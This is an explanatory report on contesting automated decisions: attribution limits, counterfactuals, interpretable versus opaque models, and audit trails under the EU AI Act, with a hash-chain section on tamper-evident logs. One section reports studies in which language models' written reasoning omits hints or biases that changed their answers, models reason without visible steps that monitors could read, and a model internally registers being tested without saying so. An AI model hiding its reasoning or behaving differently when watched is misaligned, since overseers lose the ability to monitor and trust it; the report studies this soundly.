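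Retraining a model can change which of its inputs appears most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that if inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, carry much of the same information, so a model can rely mainly on either one and predict about equally well. Which one it relies on may depend on chance events during training. Over 20 training runs on the same data, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but only by reporting ties between inputs that carry the same information.

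These rankings describe importance across all applicants, so the figures do not apply directly to a letter about one refusal. But they suggest how a shared weakness could go unnoticed. Two lenders whose models rely on different but correlated inputs might refuse the translator for the same underlying reason but state different ones, so she would have no cause to suspect a connection.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

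Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not, in general, support inferences about how changing an input would change the result. Yet most people who read that low income counted against them will conclude that a higher income would have helped. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the gap between the applicant's result and the average, as in the loan example. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect.

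The theorem concerns a user who sees the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether more income would raise or lower the applicant's chance. Two rates measure the user's success, which are how often the user is right when the answer is "raise" and how often when it is "lower". Flipping a coin scores 50% on both, and always answering "raise" scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so the rates add up to 100% either way. According to the theorem, no method of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

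The proof relies on the comparison with other applicants. Suppose more income helps an applicant at every level near her own. Changing how the model treats much higher or lower incomes does not affect her or anyone like her, but it changes the average and therefore her income's share. Suitable changes can give that share any value. Income can therefore have exactly the same share in two models, one in which more income helps her and another in which it hurts her.

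This argument applies only to models flexible enough to bend in the required places. That includes neural networks of reasonable size, but not a points-based scorecard that adds up separate scores, and attributions for a purely linear model are reliable. A more serious objection is that the theorem describes the worst case, and credit models are not built to defeat SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and moved each input up and down by a tenth of its range to see how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and other methods that examine only a model's behaviour near the applicant sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images, and the researchers could not say in advance when these methods would work.

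Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly and see what it does. Suppose the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. According to the formula in the paper, five random trials would detect such an effect about 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs together. A lender can run that many on its own model but is unlikely to offer them to every applicant.

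A provider can also choose whichever accurate explanation is most flattering to it.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

Two papers from 2026 examine which errors an explanation can expose. They set different standards of proof. Huang and Grote look for information that would justify a review of the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, want evidence strong enough that a lender ought to reverse the decision by its own standards. Taken together, their findings cover four kinds of error:

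| What went wrong | What an explanation can reveal | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains wrong data | The error, if the explanation happens to mention the wrong entry | The recorded data and a new run with correct data |
| The decision depended on race, sex or another forbidden factor | The dependence, if the explanation varies that factor | Queries of the person's own choosing |
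| The model's general pattern does not fit this person | Sometimes the pattern, but seldom why it does not fit | Further evidence and often expert help |
| Equally good models disagree about the person | Nothing | Notice of how many of them would have decided differently |

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the weakness of explanations with real German loan data. They trained a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and looked for the refused application that needed the smallest change to be approved. The tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 Deutsche Marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, which would imply that asking for more money made an applicant safer.

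If near-identical applicants should get the same answer, this proves that either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 is wrong, but not which. The applicant may have been a poor risk at both amounts, in which case the approval was the error. The researchers had let the tree grow without limit, and it was less accurate than a much smaller tree (68% against 73%), so it may be more erratic than the models lenders use. Their conclusion does not depend on that, because whenever a model treats similar people differently, the error could be in either decision.

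A person has a much better case when the lender used wrong data. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people see the data the lender used and run the model on a limited number of alternative files. If the model approves the loan on the correct data, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. Huang and Grote also prefer showing people their records to relying on counterfactuals. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage after recording the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual that gave the required ratio would alert her to the error, because she could calculate that hers was already low enough. But the software might just as easily have produced a counterfactual about her savings, which would not have revealed the error.

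Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant named Kenji, and the smallest change that would reverse the result is another year of experience, but the model would also have accepted him if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the fact about race even though it involves a larger change. A person may also need to test combinations of factors, because a model might accept a white man but reject both a white woman and a man who is not white. With five such factors, there are 31 combinations to check.

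Even the right counterfactual may not be enough. In a real case that Huang and Grote discuss, employers turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, after he did badly on personality tests. To show discrimination, he needed to connect his scores to his condition and show that the condition had little bearing on the job.

Sometimes the model has learned a sound general rule that does not apply to the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The rule is sensible, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. A counterfactual would show him that his diet raised his score, but he would need some medical knowledge to see why that was wrong in his case.

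Freiesleben and colleagues call such additional facts overruling evidence. The translator might offer signed contracts with her clients or proof that she had repaid earlier loans. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the model uses all of it in the best possible way. Lenders have no model that can process every kind of document an applicant might produce, so in practice the translator would have to persuade an employee.

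Suppose a lender could have trained 100 models that it judged equally good, and 70 of them would refuse the translator while 30 would approve her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models get it wrong. If the lender picked one at random, the chance that it misjudged her is at least 30%, assuming her data is correct. An attribution or counterfactual describes only the model that the lender picked, so she can't learn from it that the others exist.

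Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a lender would have to pay to train several models to the same standard, and that open queries might expose its business secrets. Unlimited queries could also let someone copy the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on queries and suggest that case workers help people use them well. Critics of explanation rights object that such demands exceed what society asks of human decision-makers. Some would instead have independent bodies test systems for safety. This would probably find general faults more efficiently, but it would give the individual no part in the process.

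A few queries could help the translator a great deal if she knew what to ask. She could submit her file with the same annual income spread over twelve equal deposits. If the model then approved her, she would know that the refusal depended on the timing of her pay. She could also send the same query to every lender that had refused her and compare the answers directly, which she could not do with their different explanations.

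### When the system can state its own reasons

A recruiter can ask a language model why it rejected a candidate, and many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But a model generates both kinds of explanation in the same way as any other text, and a convincing reason may have had no influence on the answer. Researchers can test for this by changing one detail of a request. If the answer changes, the detail had an effect, and an accurate explanation should mention it.

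Anthropic researchers ran such a test in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested leading models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could also infer a candidate's background from clues such as college affiliations. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, but a recruiter could have found it by changing the details that suggested race or gender and running the application again.

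Those models are now old, but newer ones may be harder to check this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the same update, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve hard problems without written steps probably needs none to sort CVs, so the factor that decides a case may never appear in the text. Neither result means that the reasoning these models do write is false.

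Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by examining a model's internal activity directly, but that activity consists of long lists of numbers that people cannot read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates the numbers into text. One copy of a language model describes the numbers, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

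Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated such findings with other methods. The tool could also reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a model had inferred from context. An auditor might use it to find that a hiring model had inferred a candidate's gender from an anonymous CV. The auditor would still have to vary the CV to learn whether this affected the result, because a model can infer a fact without using it.

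The training rewards a description only for helping the reconstruction, not directly for being true. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that this kind of translation was proving tractable and that Anthropic was basing monitors for its deployed models on such tools. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence. It has also moved from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult, to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

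These tools also require access to a model's internal activity. Anthropic has that access for Claude, but an employer using Claude through an online service does not, and neither does a candidate the employer rejects. At most, either of them can change the application and run it again.

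## Whether a system that can be explained is less accurate

A lender can avoid most of the problems with post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from the application to the score. The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. On tables of data, such as loan files, the difference in accuracy has often been small, but a new kind of opaque model has recently widened it. For free text and open-ended tasks, there may be no interpretable model that can do the job.

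### The trade-off stated exactly

Call the set of all models a lender could use F, and the interpretable ones among them I. Let R(*f*) be the error rate of a model *f* on future applicants. Then:

min R(*f*) over I ≥ min R(*f*) over F

Interpretable models are a subset of all the models available to a lender, so the best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, and may be less accurate. If one of the most accurate models is interpretable, the lender loses no accuracy by restricting itself to interpretable models.

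In practice the lender doesn't know R(*f*), because future applicants have not yet repaid or defaulted. It picks the model that does best on past applicants, and a very flexible model can fit coincidences in their records that won't recur. That may be why the unlimited decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German loan data was less accurate than a much smaller one.

This risk is greatest when data are scarce. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared two new compact models with four established methods. On three medical datasets of 155, 303 and 768 patients, the better of the two compact models beat all four. It led by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points of AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Picking the better compact model after seeing the results slightly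 overstates this lead.

Adding a post-hoc explanation or an audit trail doesn't make a model less accurate, because the model produces the same score whether or not anyone explains or logs it. The lender does have to spend money, accept some delay and take on the privacy risk of keeping more records. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) measured the delay on ten datasets. Making one prediction and explaining it took an average of 54 seconds with a general-purpose version of SHAP and 15 seconds with LIME. At 54 seconds each, 100,000 decisions would occupy one machine for about two months. Methods that first train a separate explainer needed up to 105 seconds of preparation but then took less than 0.03 seconds per decision, so delay is a poor reason to leave out an explanation.

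### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and explaining them afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the organisation could use it instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misleads a tenth of the people who rely on it, and they can't tell whether they are in that tenth.

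This argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model, since a counterfactual can be true of a single decision. Rudin still considers counterfactuals inadequate, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may not be the smallest change for the person affected.

Her other main claim is that organisations gain little or no accuracy in exchange for the opacity. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. It takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm that Rudin helped to develop produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

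- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the short model had similar rates of correct and false predictions. The short model also creates fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the answers COMPAS requires, more than half of its surveys will contain an error. But the example is weaker evidence about machine learning than it appears, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

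Credit is a better test. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

Interpretability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find faults in its data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, correcting the data and trying again.

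Rudin suggests two laws. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker law looks like the better starting point because a regulator could adopt it without deciding whether Rudin is right in general, since each organisation would have to measure the difference in accuracy for itself.

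Not everyone agrees that the gap in accuracy is usually negligible. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for a think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators, argues that interpretability regularly reduces accuracy. Opaque models often do better because they capture complicated relationships, some of which a simple model has to leave out.

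Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. No method was consistently best at classification tasks, such as sorting applicants into good and bad risks, so a lender would have to try several. The extra computing time is modest. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, the slowest interpretable method took about two minutes to tune, while a leading opaque one took eight seconds. Finding skilled staff is harder. A company that charges for each prediction will also struggle to sell a model so simple that customers could work out the predictions themselves.

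### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for her results relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model whose error rate is within a small margin ε of the best:

Rashomon set = { *f* in F : R(*f*) ≤ R* + ε }

Here R* is the lowest error rate of any model in F. If the best model misclassifies 12% of applicants and the margin is half a percentage point, the set includes every model in F that misclassifies 12.5% or fewer. Since nobody knows R*, researchers use the lowest error rate they can obtain, for example from a strong opaque method.

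Models in this set can differ a great deal. Two models that each make errors on 12% of applicants can disagree on up to 24% of them, if they never make an error on the same person. Limited data can't show which of many such models is best. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that a simple one can closely imitate. The simple model then belongs to the set too, or nearly does.

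Rudin presents this as a reason to expect accurate interpretable models, not as a proof that they exist. Similar performance across unrelated algorithms suggests that the set of accurate models is large. If one type of model clearly beats the others, the set is smaller and there is less reason to expect it to include an interpretable model.

Researchers call the existence of many equally good models "model multiplicity". The translator's lender could help her by searching these models for one that does not penalise irregular deposits, with almost no loss of accuracy, but only if someone there already suspects that the penalty is a mistake. If every lender used the same simple model, they would all make the same mistakes, although those mistakes would be easier to see.

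### Comparisons on tables of data

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. This is a good reason to try a simple model first, although the lost predictive power could matter a lot to the people affected. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, went further and stated that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated newer interpretable models, and Billa and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

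The most successful of these newer models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It fits a separate curve for each input and terms for some pairs of inputs, then sums the results. A loan officer can look at the curve for income and see how much each extra £1,000 raises the score. Traditional alternatives, such as LightGBM, combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

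Krishnamoorthy compared LightGBM and EBM on 24 real datasets from fields such as credit, health and marketing. LightGBM was right 87.85% of the time and EBM 87.41%. But the average EBM contained 2,278 table entries, not far below the 3,051 end points in LightGBM's trees. A person can easily read one EBM curve, but checking the whole model takes much more work. The three compact methods in the study used only 133 to 140 components on average, and their accuracy was between 86.6% and 86.8%. Making the model short enough to read in full more than doubled the accuracy gap with LightGBM, to at least one percentage point.

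EBM and LightGBM now face stronger competition from tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many other tables. These models can then make predictions about a new table from labelled examples without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public ranking for such comparisons, based on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 400-point lead corresponds to 91%.

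*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the ranking as of October 2026. The best version of EBM scored 1,254, the best version of LightGBM scored 1,411, and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, scored 1,957. By the formula, LightGBM should beat EBM about 71% of the time, and Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM about 98% of the time.

Elo ratings count wins without measuring their size. Eisenberg and colleagues measured it in 386 tests across four collections of datasets. EBM was 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than a foundation model called TabICLv2, but on three of the four collections it came within a point of CatBoost, a traditional tree-based method. Each test allowed at most 1,600 training examples, which suits foundation models, so the gap may be smaller for a bank with a million past loans. TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, as borrowers' finances do in a recession.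 Rudin's claim therefore still roughly holds for the opaque models of 2018, but not for the best ones of 2026.

Eisenberg and colleagues also built a compromise that uses TabICLv2 to find the 400 past cases most similar to each applicant, then fits a simple formula that gives the closest cases more weight. It was only 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2. The translator could see exactly how many points the final formula deducted for her irregular deposits, but not why TabICLv2 had compared her with those 400 borrowers. An input with no weight in the formula might still have influenced that choice.

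### When 400 extra errors are worth it

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions. An opaque model gets 12,000 wrong and an interpretable one 12,400, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. The interpretable model can still come out ahead if its clarity helps reviewers to correct more errors. Reviewers may also spoil decisions that were right, so the condition is:

(errors corrected − right decisions spoiled) with the interpretable model > the same figure with the opaque model + 400

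If reviewers never reverse a correct decision, they need to catch just over 400 extra errors because of the explanation, or 3.2% of the interpretable model's total. That seems achievable if they look at every file. If they look at a random 5,000, they will see only about 620 errors and must catch almost two-thirds of them, in addition to those they would have caught with the opaque model. Reversing even a small share of correct decisions can also cancel the gain. The interpretable model gets 87,600 decisions right, and if its explanations led reviewers to reverse just 0.5% of these, they would add 438 errors.

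The task becomes harder as the gap grows. The table applies the same calculation to the measured gaps, assuming that reviewers see every file and spoil nothing:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Extra errors per 100,000 | Share of the interpretable model's errors that reviewers must catch because of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM and LightGBM (Krishnamoorthy) | 0.44 | 440 | 3.5% |
| Most accurate compact model and LightGBM (Krishnamoorthy) | 1.04 | 1,040 | 7.9% |
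| EBM and TabICLv2, smallest gap (Eisenberg and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1,400 | 8.0% |
| EBM and TabICLv2, largest gap (Eisenberg and colleagues) | 5.1 | 5,100 | 23.1% |

Only experiments with real reviewers can show whether they catch that many errors case by case. An analyst can also offset an interpretable model's extra errors by reading the model before launch. Finding and removing one bad rule that affects 400 people would close the gap in an afternoon.

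The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If many of the opaque model's 12,000 errors affect people whom every other lender also refuses, they may do more harm than 12,400 errors that mostly affect people who can borrow elsewhere.

### Images, free text and open-ended tasks

Interpretable models do well on loan files because each column already has a meaning. A single pixel in a photograph has none, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks it was based on. A person can see which parts matched, but not how the network calculated their similarity. The accuracy gap for images therefore depends on what counts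 as interpretable. It may be close to zero if matching examples are enough, and very large if a person must be able to follow the whole calculation.

When a system has to read free text, there may be no interpretable model to compare it with. Leonelli argues that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between opaque and interpretable models, and that language models have since removed this choice in many fields. For example, a benefits office might use a language model to read a claimant's letter about a change in circumstances. A scorecard can't process the letter until someone has turned it into columns of data, so switching to one would mean giving up the whole task rather than a few points of accuracy.

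Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from the letter, such as income, residence and employment status. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how such facts affect each other's probabilities, would then do the reasoning. If the facts looked inconsistent, the network would prompt the language model to reread the letter. The decision rule would be visible, and claimants could challenge a specific link in the diagram, but a misread letter could still produce a consistent set of wrong facts. Leonelli reports no accuracy measurements and treats extracting facts from text as an unsolved problem.

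Organisations could instead ask a language model to write out its reasoning in a form that people can check, though limited evidence suggests that this lowers accuracy or requires more computing. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school maths problems. Rewarding only correct answers made the solutions harder for people to check. Rewarding solutions that a weaker model could verify kept them readable, but some accuracy was lost. Other OpenAI researchers reported in late 2025 that a smaller model with more time to reason could match a larger one while being easier to monitor. If so, organisations could use more computing to make a system easier to monitor without making it less capable. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither examined decisions about people.

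### Testing instead of explaining

Some people would allow opaque systems that have passed rigorous tests to be used in high-stakes decisions. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019 by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and regulators approve new drugs mainly on clinical trial evidence that they are safe and effective. The argument is that if a patient can reasonably take a drug that nobody fully understands, a hospital can reasonably use a diagnostic model that nobody fully understands.

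Schnurr similarly argues that clear information about a system's performance and limits can generally satisfy the AI Act's requirement that deployers be able to interpret the system's output, and that interpretable models or post-hoc explanations are needed only in particular fields. Schnurr would normally also require a system to be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as any better technology already in common use.

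The main reply is that a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the X-ray machine rather than the patient's lungs. This shortcut would have raised the model's score on images from the same hospitals, but the model could then have failed when a hospital bought new equipment. Testing at other hospitals can also expose such a fault, so the example supports wider testing as much as interpretability.

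*Interpretable Machine Learning* rejects the choice between an accurate but opaque robotic surgeon and a less accurate human one, arguing that someone could build an interpretable robotic surgeon. That possibility is a good reason to fund the attempt, but it doesn't help a patient who needs an operation before one exists.

The comparison with medicine has a more basic flaw when applied to lending. A clinical trial records outcomes for patients who receive the drug and for those who don't, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its accuracy figures therefore leave out the people it refused. The lender that refused the translator could test its model every month and never discover that she would have repaid.

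The lender could run something closer to a clinical trial by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of them, which is why lenders rarely do this. But if the freelancers in the sample repaid, their records would be evidence against every model that rejects applicants for irregular deposits, including other lenders' models.

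## Audit trails: what is recorded and what can be reconstructed

If a lender approved a random sample of freelancers it would normally refuse, and most of them repaid, it would need an audit trail to find out where its model had gone wrong. The trail can be no more accurate than the systems and people that supply its data. EU law lets the provider decide most of what the trail records.

### One refusal, field by field

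Suppose the translator applies online on 3 March. The lender's software fetches a year of deposits from her bank, calculates how regular they are and passes the result to the scoring model. The model gives her 574 points, the lender's cut-off is 600, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. A useful record would contain the following:

| Field | The translator's record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
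| Input data and source | Twelve months of deposits, as her bank supplied them at 14:01 | Was her file correct, and if not, where did the error enter? |
| Calculated inputs | A regularity figure of 0.31 | Did the lender's software mishandle correct data? |
| Model and configuration version | Version 4.2, with the settings of 1 March | Did an update change the result? |
| Output and threshold | Score of 574, cut-off of 600 | Did the refusal come from the model or from the lender's policy? |
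| Reviewer's action | Officer 17 opened the file at 14:20 and confirmed at 14:21 | Who considered the case, and for how long? |
| Later corrections | Complaint in November, score unchanged | Did the lender fix anything, and when? |

The lender has to save a copy of the deposit records the model received in March. If it saved only a link to the applicant's account, an investigator opening it in November would see eight more months of deposits and could not tell which records the model had received.

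The threshold matters because the provider usually doesn't set it. If the lender had raised the threshold from 560 to 600 the week before, the model would have given the translator the same score, and the provider's records would not show the change.

The reviewer's entry is the hardest to interpret. One minute is probably too short to study a year of deposits, but a twenty-minute gap might only mean that the officer took a break.

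Corrections should be added as new entries, with the old ones left in place, because an investigator needs to know both what the lender believed on 3 March and what it learned afterwards. The source field also helps by showing where a wrong figure came from. If a credit agency supplied it, correcting the lender's copy doesn't correct the copies the agency sends to everyone else.

### Reconstructing a decision and rerunning it

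Reconstructing a decision is different from explaining it. *Response to Consultation*, which the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposes the term "reconstructibility" for the ability to recover the chain that links data, model, decision, human oversight and the person accountable. This is one trade body's suggestion, but the distinction is useful. A lender could rerun an opaque model and get 574 again without knowing why. It could also send the translator a letter based on SHAP and then delete her file, so that nobody could check the letter. AEPROSER points out that a bank may be unable to reconstruct decisions even when its model performs well and complies with the rules.

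A lender that reruns a fixed version of a scoring model on the same inputs will get the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. It can also change one thing at a time to find what caused a decision. If the translator passes with 612 points under version 4.1, the update to 4.2 caused her refusal. After the faulty Monday update, each of the forty lenders could run Monday's applications through the previous version and list everyone whose result had changed. This requires a working copy of the old version and of the software that calculated its inputs. A lender that uses a provider's online service depends on the provider to keep both.

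Language models are much harder to rerun. They normally choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness off, the same request can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. A busy server groups requests into batches of varying size, which can change that order. The tiny difference that results can change one word and then everything after it. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

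An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can adopt that fix. One that rents a model over the internet usually can't, and the provider may change or retire the model. The organisation's record therefore has to include everything it sent, including instructions and any documents the software looked up, along with the settings, the exact model version and the full reply. An investigator can then see what happened but may not be able to test what would have happened if the deposits had been regular.

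If the same model is still available, an investigator can run it repeatedly on the same file to see how much its recommendation varies. Suppose the investigator submits the translator's file 100 times, and the model recommends refusal in 60 runs and approval in 40. Her refusal was then partly a matter of chance, even if the original reply gave sensible reasons for it.

### What Article 12 asks for

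The AI Act's logging rule, which will apply to lenders' systems from December 2027, asks for much less than the table above. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it
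- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

The article lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The article does not require the system to keep images that produced no match, so an investigator who had only the minimum logs could study false matches but not missed ones.

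Article 12 does not list what credit, hiring and benefits systems must record. It does not mention scores, thresholds or model versions, and the provider has to work out which events are relevant. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a list that suited a credit scorecard would suit an exam-marking system badly. But two providers could both comply with logs that share almost no fields, which would make it difficult to compare the translator's refusals.

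### The two logging standards

Standards bodies are supposed to supply the missing detail. Following these standards is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a provider who follows it has met the legal requirements it covers.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log AI systems in general. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds what Article 12 requires. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division of labour to a 1991 agreement between the European and international standards bodies to avoid duplicating each other's work.

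ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that national bodies voted on, describes a log entry that could hold most of the translator's record. The entry can include a timestamp, the source, the type of event (such as a user overriding the system), the inputs and outputs, and a severity level, but much of this is optional. The draft requires traceability between events only if it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

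*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes what logs must record under the draft. Most of it concerns malfunctions, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The translator's refusal would generate none of these, because the software worked as its designers intended. Other triggers in the draft are more relevant to this case. For example, a system might log an input unlike its training data, and a freelancer's deposits could qualify if the model had been trained mainly on data from salaried employees.

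Under the draft, providers choose what to log according to risk and must justify their criteria in the technical documentation. A provider that has never considered irregular income a risk might therefore log nothing about it. The draft's introduction acknowledges more generally that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability for Article 12. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This tests whether a product has departed from its specification. The translator's lender could pass easily, because the system it bought was designed to penalise irregular deposits and did so.

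Neither standard was final in mid-2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the final draft of a European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. In July, Luxembourg's overview of the field, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed both standards as under development. The first standard to support the AI Act came out that month, but it covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

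CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the AI Act standards, but the catalogue entry for CEN's logging draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. On that schedule, providers would have about six months between the standard's publication and the start of their logging duties. They would get the presumption of conformity only after the EU had cited the standard in its Official Journal.

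### Making alterations detectable

A lender facing a lawsuit might be tempted to edit its log. Software can make such changes detectable with a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash chain uses this to link the entries in a log:

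1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, attaches the first hash, and calculates a new hash from the two together.
3. It continues in the same way, so that every entry contains the hash of the one before.
4. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the lender, such as an auditor.

In symbols, H(*i*) = hash(entry *i*, H(*i* − 1)). Suppose an employee edits entry 500 to make it look as if the loan officer spent twenty minutes on the file. Its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. The employee could recalculate entry 501 and all the later ones in seconds, but the final hash would then differ from the auditor's copy. The protection therefore depends on the fourth step, because a lender that holds the only copies of its hashes can rewrite the whole log without anyone noticing.

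Checking one record against a chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every hash from that record onwards. Checking it against a hash tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, is much quicker. The software hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the last two steps until one hash, the root, remains. The lender gives the root to the auditor.

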